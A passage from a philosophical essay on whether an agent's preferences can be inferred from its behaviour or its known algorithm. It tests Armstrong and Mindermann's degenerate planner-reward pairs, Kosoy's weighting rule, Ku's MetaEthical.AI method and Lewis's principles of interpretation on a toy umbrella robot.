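Under the first pair, the robot wants nothing and follows a routine. Under the second, it wants only to do whatever it does. Under the third, it wants to do the opposite and always fails.

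The third step is to show that these pairs are short. Take the shortest program for any pair that fits the policy, whatever that pair may be. Applying its planner to its reward gives the policy. One more short instruction turns the policy into a planner that always returns it, and another adds a reward of zero. If the language can express these instructions in c bits, then

K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(shortest compatible pair) + c

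The other two pairs need only instructions such as "give 1 for following the policy" and "take the action with the highest reward", which most programming languages can express with a simple loop. All three are therefore within c bits of the shortest possible pair.

The last step negates the reward in the pair we would consider reasonable and changes the planner so that it reverses the sign of any reward before using it. The two changes cancel out, so the policy stays the same. The robot's payoffs of 8, 6, 0 and 10 become −8, −6, 0 and −10, and its planner now looks for the lowest score. Before the forecast, the scores are −6.6 with the umbrella and −7 without it, so the robot leaves the umbrella at home, as before. Reversing both parts takes only a few bits, and doing it again restores the original pair, so the two pairs must be close in length. But being caught in the rain without an umbrella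 is the best outcome under the reversed payoffs.

Penalizing running time doesn't reliably exclude the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that (p_π, 0) takes no longer than the policy itself. The other two pairs are slower with a simple planner, which has to run the whole policy once for each action to find out which one earns a 1 from R_π. But they can be nearly as fast as the policy if the planner can read the reward's program, detect that it only checks for agreement with the policy, and run the policy once. Limiting the length of just the planner or just the reward doesn't exclude all the degenerate pairs, because each has one trivial half. Requiring the halves to have similar lengths excludes these three pairs but still allows mixtures of them, such as a robot that follows a routine in some states and is rewarded for whatever it does in the others.

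### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest, but not that the reasonable pair is longer than they are. If the reasonable pair were the shortest, the size of c would matter a great deal. If an observer halves the probability of a pair for each extra bit, a degenerate pair one bit longer than the reasonable pair would be half as likely, but one 20 bits longer would be about a million times less likely.

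Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable pair is much longer than the shortest one. They say they can't easily make this precise, because a precise definition of "reasonable" would probably solve the whole problem. They give three arguments for the conjecture.

The first argument is that human irrationality is very detailed. In one experiment on anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a later judgement, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full description of someone's planner would have to include the strength of this bias in every situation and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The second argument is that judgements of rationality vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about which choices are rational in the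 Allais paradox, a puzzle about lotteries. Some changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other side. A division into planner and reward therefore contains information about whoever made it. The third argument is that people have looked for a simple way to derive someone's values from their behaviour for a very long time and haven't found one.

A reviewer of an earlier draft of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper objected that it assumed without justification that the reasonable pair was complex, and that the constants in its theorems might be too large for the results to be impressive. The reviewer still expected the central claim to hold, and later found their explanation of the assumption convincing. But the explanation was informal, and the published version still states this part as a conjecture.

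### The comparison with physics

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by applying laws to initial conditions, much as Armstrong and Mindermann explain a policy by applying a planner to a reward. If E is everything that ever happens, one degenerate theory says that the universe begins as an empty void and the only law is "E happens". Another says that the initial conditions already contain all of E and the laws do nothing. We can build both from the best theory with a few extra instructions, so both are nearly as short. If such short degenerate theories mean that we can't find a person's values by looking for the shortest description, they should also mean that we can't find the laws of nature that way, which few philosophers of science would accept.

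Kokotajlo also argued that the shortest program for the policy might consist of the reasonable planner and the reasonable reward. The degenerate pairs would then contain that program plus a few instructions, which would make them slightly longer. None of the arguments for the conjecture excludes this, because the reasonable pair can be very complex and still be the simplest source of a very complex policy. Failing to find a short description so far doesn't exclude it either, since physicists are also still searching for a simple theory.

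Armstrong answered that the two cases involve different tasks. Physicists want to know what happens and what would happen in other circumstances. The corresponding knowledge about a person is the policy, and dividing it into a planner and a reward is an extra step. Kokotajlo thought that physicists also need their division into laws and initial conditions. If the only law is "E happens", changing the initial conditions changes nothing, so we would conclude that posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would have been harmless.

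Even if Kokotajlo is right about that, the wrong choice can do more harm with values. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Occam's razor favours Einstein's version, but either theory would do for making predictions. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make identical predictions, yet an AI would act very differently depending on which it maximised. A commenter described someone who drinks coffee but would prefer not to need it. An AI might correctly treat drinking the coffee as a mistake. By similar reasoning, it might decide that people who avoid heroin are making a mistake, because they would want it if they tried it.

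One commenter in the debate with Kokotajlo would have been astonished to find that people have a reward in their heads that drives what they do. This commenter thought that many divisions would have about the same length, so the right one was unlikely to be the shortest. Another suggested using what people say about themselves, such as "if I was more rational, I would be exercising right now". Armstrong replied that such statements are themselves behaviour, and that treating them as honest evidence about preferences takes a further assumption. He also thought that two bits of information would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but that others almost as bad would replace them. An observer who excluded all of these too would have defined the right pair by hand.

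Kokotajlo's hypothesis fails a small test on the robot with 100 forecasts. The shortest program that reproduces the robot's choices probably doesn't contain the payoffs 8, 6, 0 and 10, because it can compute the credence in rain and compare it with 1/3. If we compress only these choices, we get the robot that stores a threshold, not the one that stores a payoff table. Including the table might make the program shorter if the robot also had to choose between hats, routes and insurance policies. Kokotajlo suspected that brevity alone would not be enough. He expected the simplest account of a brain to have many components, and thought people would need a philosophical debate to decide which components an AI should serve and which it should improve on.

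### The information argument

Armstrong restated his case in 2021 in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*. He argued that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than the person's policy, so nobody can derive them from the policy alone. The missing information has to come from normative assumptions. A commenter doubted the premise because behaviour contains a great deal of information unrelated to preferences. Armstrong replied that the hypothesis "humans are always fully rational and always take the action they want to" explains all human behaviour and is strictly simpler than any explanation that includes biases.

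Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, illustrates the argument with a person who prefers either milk or dark chocolate and bids for it in an auction. The rules give them a reason to bid what the chocolate is really worth to them. Suppose we add an anchoring effect, so that they bid more after hearing a high number. The number might bias them, or it might make them really value chocolate more. The bids are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which is true.

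Kokotajlo had objected to an earlier version of this argument, saying that a more informative description need not be longer. The shortest program for a policy might also reveal the biases, in which case including them would add no length. Armstrong accepted that this was possible, but said that nobody had found a simple way to get the biases from the policy.

Armstrong's claim holds for the umbrella robot. Its choices reveal the threshold of 1/3 but not how bad each mistake would be, since many payoff tables share that threshold. The policy doesn't contain the four payoffs, but an observer with white-box access can read them in r2, so the information argument doesn't directly apply. A short description of the registers would still have to include both the payoffs and the forecast reliabilities in r5, and their length doesn't show which of the two is the utility.

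The amount of missing information is also uncertain. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which identifying human preferences takes few normative assumptions, which people can supply by labelling a few examples. In 2021 he suggested that an AI that already understood human concepts might only need to be told to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. He didn't expect this exact instruction to work, but thought it would come much closer than other approaches.

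### Kosoy's rule

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann about behaviour. Her rule weighs how simple a utility function is against how hard it would be to serve it as well by chance. *PreDCA*, a summary of her plan for an AI that would assist its user, gives the formula

weight of U ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / P(a random policy does at least as well by U as the agent's policy)

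The weight of U halves with each extra bit in its description, and doubles each time the chance that a random policy would do as well falls by half. The penalty for length stops us from calling a table extremely good at being exactly the table it is, because the table's long description cancels out the apparent success.

Suppose the umbrella robot's payoff table takes 20 bits to write. A program for its 100 choices takes 40 bits, 30 to turn forecasts into credences and 10 to compare those credences with 1/3. Suppose also that the random policy tosses a coin for each forecast, and that the robot is never indifferent, so any change to its policy would make the policy worse.

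| Utility function | Length in bits | Chance that a random policy does at least as well | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The payoff table | 20 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2⁸⁰ |
| 1 for doing what the robot does | 40 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2⁶⁰ |
| 0 for everything | 1 | 1 | 2⁻¹ |
| The payoff table with its signs reversed | 21 | 1 | 2⁻²¹ |
| −1 for doing what the robot does | 41 | 1 | 2⁻⁴¹ |

The rule ranks the payoff table above all three degenerate rewards and the reversed payoffs. Every policy does at least as well as the robot's under a utility of zero and under both reversed utilities, so nothing offsets the penalty for length. The reversed utilities rank lowest because they take more bits to describe. The reward for doing what the robot does ranks second because the policy takes more bits to describe than the payoff table. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy argues that contrived utilities of this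 kind will typically fail a related test.

Kosoy's rule prefers short descriptions, but it also gives credit to a utility only if the agent serves it well. It can therefore distinguish a utility from its reverse, which simplicity alone could hardly do. The rule is charitable in assuming that agents serve their own utilities well. That is reasonable for most agents, but the rule would assign the wrong utility to an agent that constantly defeated its own purposes.

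The result also depends on the random policy. Suppose a fault makes the robot choose wrongly for 10 of the 100 forecasts, and describing the fault takes 10 bits. If all mistakes are equally bad, the chance that coin tosses would score as well as the robot on the payoff table is about 2⁻⁵⁶, so the table's weight falls to about 2³⁶. The reward for doing what the robot does now takes 50 bits to describe, but the robot still scores perfectly on it, so its weight is 2⁵⁰. The rule would therefore imply that the robot wants to make its mistakes. A reader of *PreDCA* similarly worried that if a person makes more choices than the number of bits needed to describe their brain, the rule might identify their utility as acting exactly as that brain does.

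Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, suggest a different baseline, in which simpler policies are more likely. The faulty robot's policy then has a probability of at least 2⁻⁵⁰, so the reward for doing what the robot does has a weight of at most 1. The payoff table could have a weight of up to 2²⁰, but no higher, because the faultless policy takes only 40 bits and does better than the robot. This baseline deals with the contrived reward, but a commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggested that Kosoy's related measure might give some very capable agents low scores, since explicit optimisation algorithms can be short programs.

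Another approach is to limit the candidates in advance. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) defines a measure of goal-directedness that can use a known utility function, a class of possible ones or a set of variables. An observer who leaves contrived utilities out of the class doesn't need to penalise their length, but has to justify leaving them out.

Kosoy's rule excludes the rescaled pair only if the observer already knows the robot's credences. If the credences are unknown, a table with 4, 6, 0 and 10 takes no more bits to write than one with 8, 6, 0 and 10. For simplicity, Kosoy first considers inferring a utility function when the agent's starting beliefs are known. Even then, the answer may depend on the description language. She remarks that there is no standard way to give a utility function to a rock, but expects more stable results for highly capable agents. She conjectured that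 two utility functions with the same ideal policy are equivalent in a certain local sense, then added a note that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true.

Kosoy also points out that the inference is presumably reliable only for agents that already pursue their goals almost perfectly, and those agents don't need an AI's help. For less capable agents, errors in the inferred utility might cancel out the benefit of the AI's greater ability. As one remedy, she considers giving the AI faster hardware than the agent has, so that the AI can pursue the same utility with more computation.

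### Values as a pattern in reward signals

In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell look for the simplest description of a person's reward signals. They start from the idea that the brain treats these signals as evidence about its own values, and compare this with watching a computer-generated object on television. The object doesn't exist, but viewers can discover a scratch on it and predict that the scratch will still be there later. It is "a thing" because the simplest description of the changing images is that they show one object from different sides. In the same way, they argue, a person's values exist to the extent that we can compactly describe the person's reward signals as coming from one consistent valuation. They accept that this is an empirical bet, and that if the signals don't compress well in this way, people don't have such values.

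Suppose the umbrella robot receives a reward after each outing and keeps a record: 10, 10, 8, 0, 10, 6 and so on. If we know the weather on each outing and whether the robot had its umbrella, a table of four numbers reproduces a record of any length. Unlike the robot's choices, the record gives us a reason to prefer the original payoffs to the rescaled ones. A description using the rescaled payoffs is slightly longer because it needs an extra instruction to double the rewards in rain. But an observer must first know which of the robot's unlabelled signals is the reward. The table also describes a pattern in that signal, which the robot may not store in any variable.

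The proposal distinguishes a change in values from a change in beliefs about them. Ageing and pregnancy can change a person's reward signals for years. If two valuations, one for before the change and one for after, describe the signals better than a single valuation does, Wentworth and Lorell say the person's values have changed. Someone who expects to enjoy power may instead feel unexpectedly squeamish about hurting others to get it. If they would have felt this way all along, they have learned something about their values, which haven't changed. A commenter raised the case of rats that came to want salt when they were short of it, and preferred to say that the rats had valued bodily balance throughout. The reply was that this is right if a single valuation compresses the signals best, and that otherwise the rats' values changed.

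Faulty signals are harder to handle. When half of a television screen turns blue, viewers conclude that the set has broken, not that the object on screen has become a blue square. Wentworth and Lorell likewise treat a drug rush as a faulty signal, because drugs are known to interfere with reward signals. Suppose the robot's reward is always 10 on Tuesdays. "The signal sticks at 10 on Tuesdays" is about as long as "on Tuesdays, the robot values every outcome at 10", and both reproduce the record. To choose between them, we need to know what a working reward signal should look like.

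Some drug users would reject the comparison with a broken television. One commenter noted that people may say they love a drug, and argued that whether they see its effect as an intrusion depends on how they feel about themselves taking it. That would make endorsement the test again. Another commenter described a child whose friends admire hard work and who learns to feel good about being dutiful. With other parents, the same child might have learned to feel good about solving puzzles. Either history could produce signals that compress well, so the child can't later use brevity to decide whether to welcome the influence.

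### Is brevity neutral?

An observer who prefers short descriptions still has to make several choices, including which language to write them in, and these can introduce assumptions about what is worth wanting. If the language has a built-in command for maximising expected utility, accounts of people as rational will be short. A built-in library of psychological biases would shorten accounts that treat some of people's choices as mistakes. Armstrong's suggestion about psychology research in effect adds such a library, and he openly presents it as a normative assumption. A standard language with neither would still have built-in commands, and nobody has shown that any particular set is fair to all accounts of what people want.

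The observer also has to choose what to compress, and for the umbrella robot each choice gives a different result. Its choices compress to a threshold of 1/3. A short description of its registers keeps both r2 and r5 but does not indicate which is the utility. Its reward signals compress to the payoff table, but only for an observer who already knows which signals are rewards. One could defend compressing the reward signals by arguing that they have a special connection to what an agent cares about, but that argument relies on a view about values rather than on description length.

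Finally, human values may be complicated. Suppose someone makes 10,000 choices between two options, and a short utility function explains all but one of them. The exception is a well-paid job they turned down to keep a promise to a friend who had died. Under Kosoy's rule with coin tosses, if all mistakes are equally bad, explaining this choice is worth about 13 bits. If the value of keeping such promises takes 30 bits to describe, the rule favours treating the refusal as a mistake. This may be sensible for predicting the next 10,000 choices, but the person may regard turning down the job as the most important decision of their life.

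Kokotajlo thought that the shortest account of a person's behaviour could sometimes be the right one. He described someone who professes to care about the poor but gives little, gives it conspicuously and chooses ineffective charities. We could say that this person cares and add a separate excuse for each of these facts, or say that the person wants to appear to care. Kokotajlo was inclined to believe the second account, which is shorter. It may well be true of many donors, but the longer account is true of some people, who do care about the poor and are also vain, forgetful and badly informed.

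## 2019 to 2020: labelling a fully known algorithm

An observer who can see inside an algorithm doesn't have to rely on brevity alone. In 2019 June Ku combined brevity with requirements about rationality in a method for reading values from a brain. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong argued that even an observer who knows every step of an algorithm can't tell which parts are preferences without adding premises about what preferences are like.

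### Ku's selection of a decision algorithm

In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku supposes that an AI has unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of a brain. For every state the brain could be in, the model gives the state that would follow, even if the brain never actually gets there. The AI considers every decision algorithm that has credences and preferences, along with every way of translating brain states into states of that algorithm. It keeps only the combinations that satisfy

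f(τ(b)) = δ(f(b))

Here b is a state of the brain together with its input, τ(b) is the state that follows, f is the translation, and δ is one step of the decision algorithm. For every b, letting the brain run and then translating (the left side) must give the same result as translating first and then running the decision algorithm (the right side).

Suppose the umbrella robot's r1 holds 0.3 when a forecast of rain arrives. If we run the machine first, r1 rises to 0.6, which we translate as a credence of 0.6 in rain. If we translate first, we have an agent with a credence of 0.3 in rain who hears the forecast, and Bayes's rule also raises the agent's credence to 0.6.

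Without the words "for every b", an observer could list the states a rock passes through, pair each one with a step of a chess program, and conclude that the rock plays chess. The pairing fails because it doesn't cover what the rock would have done if its opponent had moved differently. In the discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021), Ku credits the philosopher David Chalmers with the account of when a physical system implements a computation.

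Many decision algorithms will still pass. According to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, the right one is whichever best satisfies four more requirements:

- It compresses the brain's transitions, so that describing the brain takes less space with the algorithm than without it.
- Its credences are coherent. They obey the laws of probability and agree with the causal models that the brain itself represents.
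- It is instrumentally rational, so its decisions serve its preferences, including its preferences about what to value.
- It is "ambitious", explaining as much of the brain as possible.

Ku's shorter description of the method has "maximizing charity" in place of coherence and rationality.

Nobody can run this procedure on a brain. Ku wrote it as a program for an infinitely powerful computer, in a language based on set theory, and had automated tests for about 42% of its parts. Kolmogorov complexity was the only part Ku knew to be uncomputable. A finite approximation could replace it, but the running time would still be astronomical. Ku called the work a scaffold in which anyone who disagreed with a component could replace it.

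### Which requirement excludes which reading

The umbrella robot is small enough for us to apply the requirements by hand. The table compares the original reading with the three degenerate pairs, the reversed pair and the rescaled pair.

| Reading of the robot | Extra length | Does it choose what it prefers? | What the reading explains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original credence and payoffs | none | yes | credence, scores and choice |
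| Wants nothing and follows a routine | at most a few bits | yes, because all outcomes tie | nothing |
| Wants to do whatever it does | a few bits | yes | choice only |
| Wants to do the opposite and always fails | a few bits | no | choice only |
| Reversed payoffs, lowest score wins | a few bits | no | credence, scores and choice |
| Rescaled credence and payoffs | a few bits | yes | credence, scores and choice |

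All six readings can match every transition if the "routine" or the contrived reward can contain the rest of the program. The ambition criterion excludes the first two degenerate pairs, in which the robot wants nothing or wants only to do what it does. When a rain forecast raises r1 from 0.3 to 0.6, the original reading explains the change as an agent learning about the weather. Under the two excluded pairs, the robot has no use for a credence in rain, so the change is just another mechanical step.

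Instrumental rationality excludes the robot that always fails, and it is the only requirement that excludes the reversed pair, which has coherent credences and explains as much as the original. Compression hardly helps, as Armstrong and Mindermann found for behaviour. Looking inside the robot doesn't change this, because the minus signs are in the translation of r2, not in the register itself. An observer who considered only length and fit would therefore have almost no reason to think the robot dislikes getting soaked.

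Only compression can help with the rescaled pair. The translation that produces it has to double the odds of rain in r1 and halve the rain payoffs in r2, so it is longer than one that leaves the numbers alone. But the shorter translation isn't always right. If an engineer noticed that the odds of rain in r1 were consistently half the true odds, and compensated by doubling the rain payoffs in r2, the rescaled reading would describe the design better, but the rule would still select the numbers as stored.

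### Is charity a rule of interpretation?

Charity is therefore the most important part of Ku's method, since it determines whether the robot likes or dislikes getting wet. A robot could hold the usual 8, 6, 0 and 10 in r2 but select the lower score in its last step. Before the forecast it would take the umbrella, because 6.6 is lower than 7. After a forecast of rain it would leave the umbrella at home, because 4 is lower than 7.2. By Ku's requirements, its payoffs are −8, −6, 0 and −10, and it likes being caught in the rain. An AI that served this robot would hide the robot's umbrella on wet days. The engineer who built the robot might instead say that the payoffs are correct and the last step contains a sign error.

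If this is the only such robot, I would be wrong to call the charitable reading a moral judgement, because it follows from what "desire" means.

A desire for something is a state that leads an agent towards what it believes will bring that thing about. So a table that always steers the robot away from the outcomes it gives high numbers is a poor candidate for a desire for those outcomes.

But charity also determines which choices count as mistakes, which is part of what Armstrong and Mindermann mean by a normative assumption. This matters more when the agent is a person. A student who puts off an essay until the deadline has passed may have wanted to write it and failed, or may have preferred an evening with friends each time. The more rational an interpreter assumes the student is, the more of the student's failures the interpreter will count as preferences. Someone has to decide how much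 irrationality to accept for the sake of a shorter or broader explanation.

Lewis used two principles where Ku speaks of charity. Under his Rationalization Principle, the beliefs and desires we ascribe to Karl should give him good reasons for what he does. His Principle of Charity concerns what Karl ought to believe and desire. In its more careful form, it requires that a common method of reasoning lead from our evidence to our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to his. It also requires that a common set of basic values lead from our beliefs to our desires and from Karl's beliefs to his. The match need only be approximate, since Karl's upbringing may have given him different tastes, such as a liking for raw eel.

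Rationalization implies that the robot with the faulty last step likes rain, whereas Charity implies that it wants to stay dry, as we do, and keeps failing to. Ku's requirements are closer to Rationalization, which doesn't require a view about what is worth wanting.

But rationalization alone may not be enough. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* mentions an objection by the philosopher Williams, who described "bubble" interpretations, in which a person is almost certain that nothing happens outside their immediate surroundings and doesn't care about anything that might. Such a person could still have coherent credences and choose rationally. A brain model would exclude some bubbles, because people's thoughts about distant places affect their other thoughts. Lewis's Charity excludes them more directly, through separate requirements on beliefs and desires.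 Under the first, someone with ordinary evidence ought to believe in distant places. This requirement would also count against the rescaled pair, since a sensible method applied to the rainfall records gives 0.3 and not 0.46. Under the second, the person ought to care about distant places, which is a normative assumption in the full sense.

Interpreters will apply this second requirement differently. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that three people with different desires and beliefs would each interpret the same woman charitably but reach a different result.

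Comparing an agent with others of its kind may settle some cases without appealing to anyone's values. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis admitted that he had stated his problem too individualistically, in a way that would suit Karl only if Karl were a unique being. If the faulty robot came off a production line with a thousand others that select the higher score, we could say that r2 normally works as a payoff table and that this robot's last step is broken, which supports the engineer's reading. The comparison doesn't help when the whole production line shares the mistake, and many human biases are shared in this way.

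### Armstrong's three levels of knowledge

In his 2020 post, Armstrong added a third level to black-box and white-box knowledge. "Structured white-box" knowledge includes labels for what the algorithm's parts do, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". People have a mixture of black-box and structured white-box knowledge about one another. We see what others do, and our everyday understanding of minds lets us guess that someone who freezes on stage is afraid.

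Complete knowledge of one level doesn't determine the next. Several algorithms can produce the same behaviour, as the payoff-table robot and the one that stores only 1/3 do. Engineers who model an unknown system usually choose whichever model suits the job. A straight-line fit is good enough for rough work but not for calibrating a particle detector. Armstrong thought that simplicity also helps a great deal in choosing an algorithm to explain behaviour, but that it would not help in the same way in labelling the algorithm.

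If labels are only words, we can attach any word to any part of the algorithm, as in Armstrong's diagram, which has a module called "Tuna". We could rule out "Tuna" by requiring that observations affect both beliefs and preferences, and that both of these affect the action selector. Armstrong allowed the arrow from observations to preferences because human preferences do change, and because he didn't want one stray neuron to make the method fail. But beliefs and preferences then occupy the same position in the diagram, so we can swap their labels and still meet the requirement.

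A small change to the umbrella robot shows how complete the swap can be. Let r2 hold 8, 2, 0 and 10, so that the two numbers for each action add up to 10. With r1 at 0.3, the scores are 3.8 with the umbrella and 7 without it. After a forecast of rain they are 5.6 and 4. Now divide the numbers in r2 by 10 and call them credences about two outcomes, X and Y. With an umbrella, the robot gives X a probability of 0.8 and Y a probability of 0.2. Without one, it is certain of Y. Call 0.3 and 0.7, the two numbers we used to read as the chances of rain and dry weather, its utilities for X and Y:

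| | Umbrella | No umbrella |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the forecast | 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38 | 1 × 0.7 = 0.7 |
| After a forecast of rain | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 | 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 |

Every score is a tenth of the original, so the robot always makes the same choice as before. Its beliefs are now fixed, and its tastes change with the forecast.

Armstrong's other relabelling moves the boundaries between the modules. "Beliefs" and "preferences" shrink to conduits that only pass signals along, and the action selector absorbs everything else. In the umbrella robot, the conduits could be two wires, with all five registers inside the selector. This is nearly the same as the degenerate pair in which the robot has no preferences and follows a routine. It is also a simpler description, because we no longer have to say where the modules begin and end. In the degenerate pairs with contrived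 rewards, the preferences module instead absorbs almost everything, leaving only a small selector.

### Premises about preferences

Armstrong's remedy is to give the labels more content. He suggested, for example, the premise that preferences change much more slowly than beliefs. This excludes the swapped reading, in which the "preferences" change with every forecast while the "beliefs" stay fixed. For people he listed many more premises, such as that a particular behaviour shows a bias, that red faces and shouting indicate anger, and that sudden changes of preference accompany large personal crises. With enough premises of this kind, only something that is clearly a preference should fit the label. Armstrong held that people have to supply these premises explicitly, because observation can give us at most white-box knowledge.

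Part of this claim is plainly right. We can measure how quickly each register changes, but no measurement shows that a slow register deserves the name "preferences". The premise is also unreliable alone, since the forecast table r5 may change more slowly than the payoffs. But Armstrong's premises are of different kinds. The premise that preferences usually change slowly is a generalization about minds, which someone could accept without any opinion about how to live. "This behaviour shows a bias" is a judgment that the person made a mistake. Armstrong called both kinds "structural assumptions", because some concern beliefs or other parts of the agent, and the shared name makes the difference easy to miss.

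Ku's requirements, which don't involve speed, exclude both relabellings. If r1 is a credence, its rise from 0.3 to 0.6 follows from r5 and Bayes's rule. If r1 is a taste, we have to accept that the robot's tastes happen to obey Bayes's rule, which explains less. The conduit labels explain almost nothing. Armstrong could reply that Ku has chosen other premises, since nothing in the algorithm establishes that whatever obeys Bayes's rule is a belief. That seems correct, though it is hard to name hidden parts in any science without such premises.

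A commenter on Armstrong's post doubted that simplicity would favour the conduits. A program built from reusable parts is usually shorter than one full of copied code, and describing the boundaries between parts adds little length. The commenter's example was an ice hockey match. If we describe what each team wants separately from how it plays, we need to change very little of the description when the teams switch ends for the second period. Armstrong answered that the best division for shortening a description is unlikely to be the best one for finding preferences. He added that a division may look natural to us only because we already have a theory of mind.

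He considered this an empirical question. In his pessimistic scenario, people's beliefs, biases and preferences are so entangled that they can't be told apart even with extensive examples. In his optimistic scenario, a few premises are enough to separate them, and an algorithm that learned to identify any one of the three could easily identify the others.

### The spring and the blue-minimizing robot

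The relabellings assume that some part of the system is its preferences. This can fail for a weight on a spring. If we pull the weight 2 centimetres from rest and the spring's stiffness is 3 newtons per centimetre, the spring pulls back with a force of 6 newtons. The force carries information about where the weight is, as a belief would, and it also moves the weight back, as a desire would. We could call the stiffness a value because it doesn't change when the weight moves. But the law "force equals stiffness times distance" already predicts everything the spring will do, and adding beliefs and desires only makes the description longer. The spring should therefore not count as having a decision algorithm under Ku's compression requirement.

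A thermostat with a dial comes slightly closer to an agent. A metal strip bends with the temperature, and the dial sets the temperature at which the strip flips a switch, so one part tracks the world and another sets a target. In the discussion of Ku's 2021 talk, a commenter observed that we can't say what the thermostat is for until we know whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner, and concluded that desires depend on an agent's surroundings as well as its brain. Ku replied that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states, and that a system comes to refer to outside things by reasoning about what causes those states.

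Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes a robot that moves forward, sweeps a camera around and fires a laser at anything whose blue value passes a threshold. Anyone watching would say that it wants to rid the world of blue. When someone installs a projector that casts a blue hologram, the robot fires repeatedly at the hologram and ignores the projector, which is grey. If someone puts a colour-inverting lens over its camera, the robot doesn't resist, and afterwards it shoots at yellow things.

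Alexander then adds a module with human-level intelligence that learns how holograms work. The robot keeps firing at the hologram, because nothing in its program lets this knowledge affect the laser. Alexander says that patching the goal to "minimize whatever looks blue through the present lens, except holograms" would be like overfitting a curve. He calls the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". If anyone had a goal, it was the people who built the machine, who may have wanted to attack enemies in blue uniforms.

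Adding a real utility variable to a robot doesn't necessarily make clear what it wants. In the comments, Wei Dai imagined a robot that models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that its laser will change a blue cell's colour, and gives blue cells negative utility. An observer could find that utility in its code. But the world isn't such a grid, so it is unclear what the robot wants to happen in the world. One commenter thought it wanted whatever would reduce blue cells in its model, which may not correspond to any coherent preference about reality.

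A commenter on Armstrong's post raised the general objection that an agent might have variables a, b, c and d, while its preferences are some function of them, f(a, b, c, d), that only onlookers calculate. The robot that stores only the threshold of 1/3 is an example. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting a robot, and said that a labelling other than the programmer's might be clearer or more useful to us.

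*Descriptive vs. specifiable values* (2022) suggests that people may be like this too, with many inborn influences on behaviour and no component that constitutes their values. A good description of their values might still be enough to help them, but it would not tell us how to change those values, whereas we can change the umbrella robot's values by editing an entry in r2.

### A role, a stance or a reason to help

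Whether an absent variable matters depends on what we do when we call something a utility. Lewis, a functionalist, held that a mental state is whatever fills a certain role. As Hattiangadi and Stefánsson describe his method, we take the platitudes of common sense, replace each mental word with a variable, and look for the states that fit. For the umbrella robot, we might look for an x that changes with evidence and a y that doesn't, which together produce scores that settle the choice, and we would find r1 and r2.

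On this view, the structural criteria are part of the definition of "desire". An observer who uses them relies on a prior view of what desires are, just as someone looking for a kidney relies on knowing what kidneys do, but not on a view about which desires are good.

More than one candidate may fill the role, however. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that interpreters who rely on existing decision theories face three unwelcome possibilities. The theory may allow several interpretations, as happens with the umbrella robot under the Jeffrey-Bolker transformation. It may not apply to ordinary people. Or it may need information that the physical facts don't supply, such as a preference for tea over coffee, which is already a mental state. Lewis had already said that, given proof that two interpretations satisfied every constraint perfectly, he would conclude that some constraint was missing.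 He called this a credo, and it is hard to see what could count against it.

Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, thinks that critics have often misunderstood Lewis, including on the role of such theorems. Lewis required only that people be rational enough to make sense overall, which leaves plenty of room for error. Elliott also shows that Lewis often treated a person's whole system of beliefs and desires as the unit. Lewis wrote in a letter that common sense gives "no good guidance" on how the system splits into smaller states. We assign probabilities and utilities to the system much as we assign numbers to temperatures. Air at 20 degrees doesn't have the number 20 stored in it. So a Lewisian functionalist can say that the threshold robot prefers being dry without finding a register that stores that preference. This view preserves the claim that the robot has preferences but gives up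 the search for a single utility variable.

Others treat the attribution as a stance an observer takes for a purpose. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson read him as holding that we project these categories onto a physical world. The idea owes something to W. V. Quine, who argued that there is never a uniquely correct way to determine what someone means and believes (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*).

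Ku uses Dennett's stance to specify the roles but holds that the states filling them are real. The commenter who raised the thermostat example questioned this. Someone who knew the position of every particle in a brain could predict which button a person would press without mentioning wants. In response to Ku's claim that one attribution explains the brain better than another, the commenter asked, "better explanation for whom?" The commenter would want to tell a being with that knowledge to model people by their own standards for what counts as a belief or desire. Ku can answer that the roles exist whether or not the being is interested in them, but its lack of interest shows that predictive success alone doesn't determine which level of description to use.

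The third position is that the label is correct but doesn't settle what to promote. Under Alexander's post, one commenter objected to the idea that seeming to pursue something gives you a reason to pursue it, even after you have decided that you don't want it. This commenter would answer questions about their own values by deferring to a wiser version of themselves. Another replied that, on reflection, they still gave a good deal of weight to their primitive values. A third commenter imagined a robot that gives fine answers about wanting to become wiser and kinder, then goes back to shooting blue things with its laser. The robot's construction doesn't determine whether its answers should count for more than its shooting, so ranking the answers higher is our choice.

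Lewis mentioned the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a case where no interpretation fits perfectly. Suppose a woman steals small things she could easily afford, throws them away and dreads doing it again. A model of her brain contains a quantity that rises when she is near the goods and leads her to take them if she believes nobody is watching.

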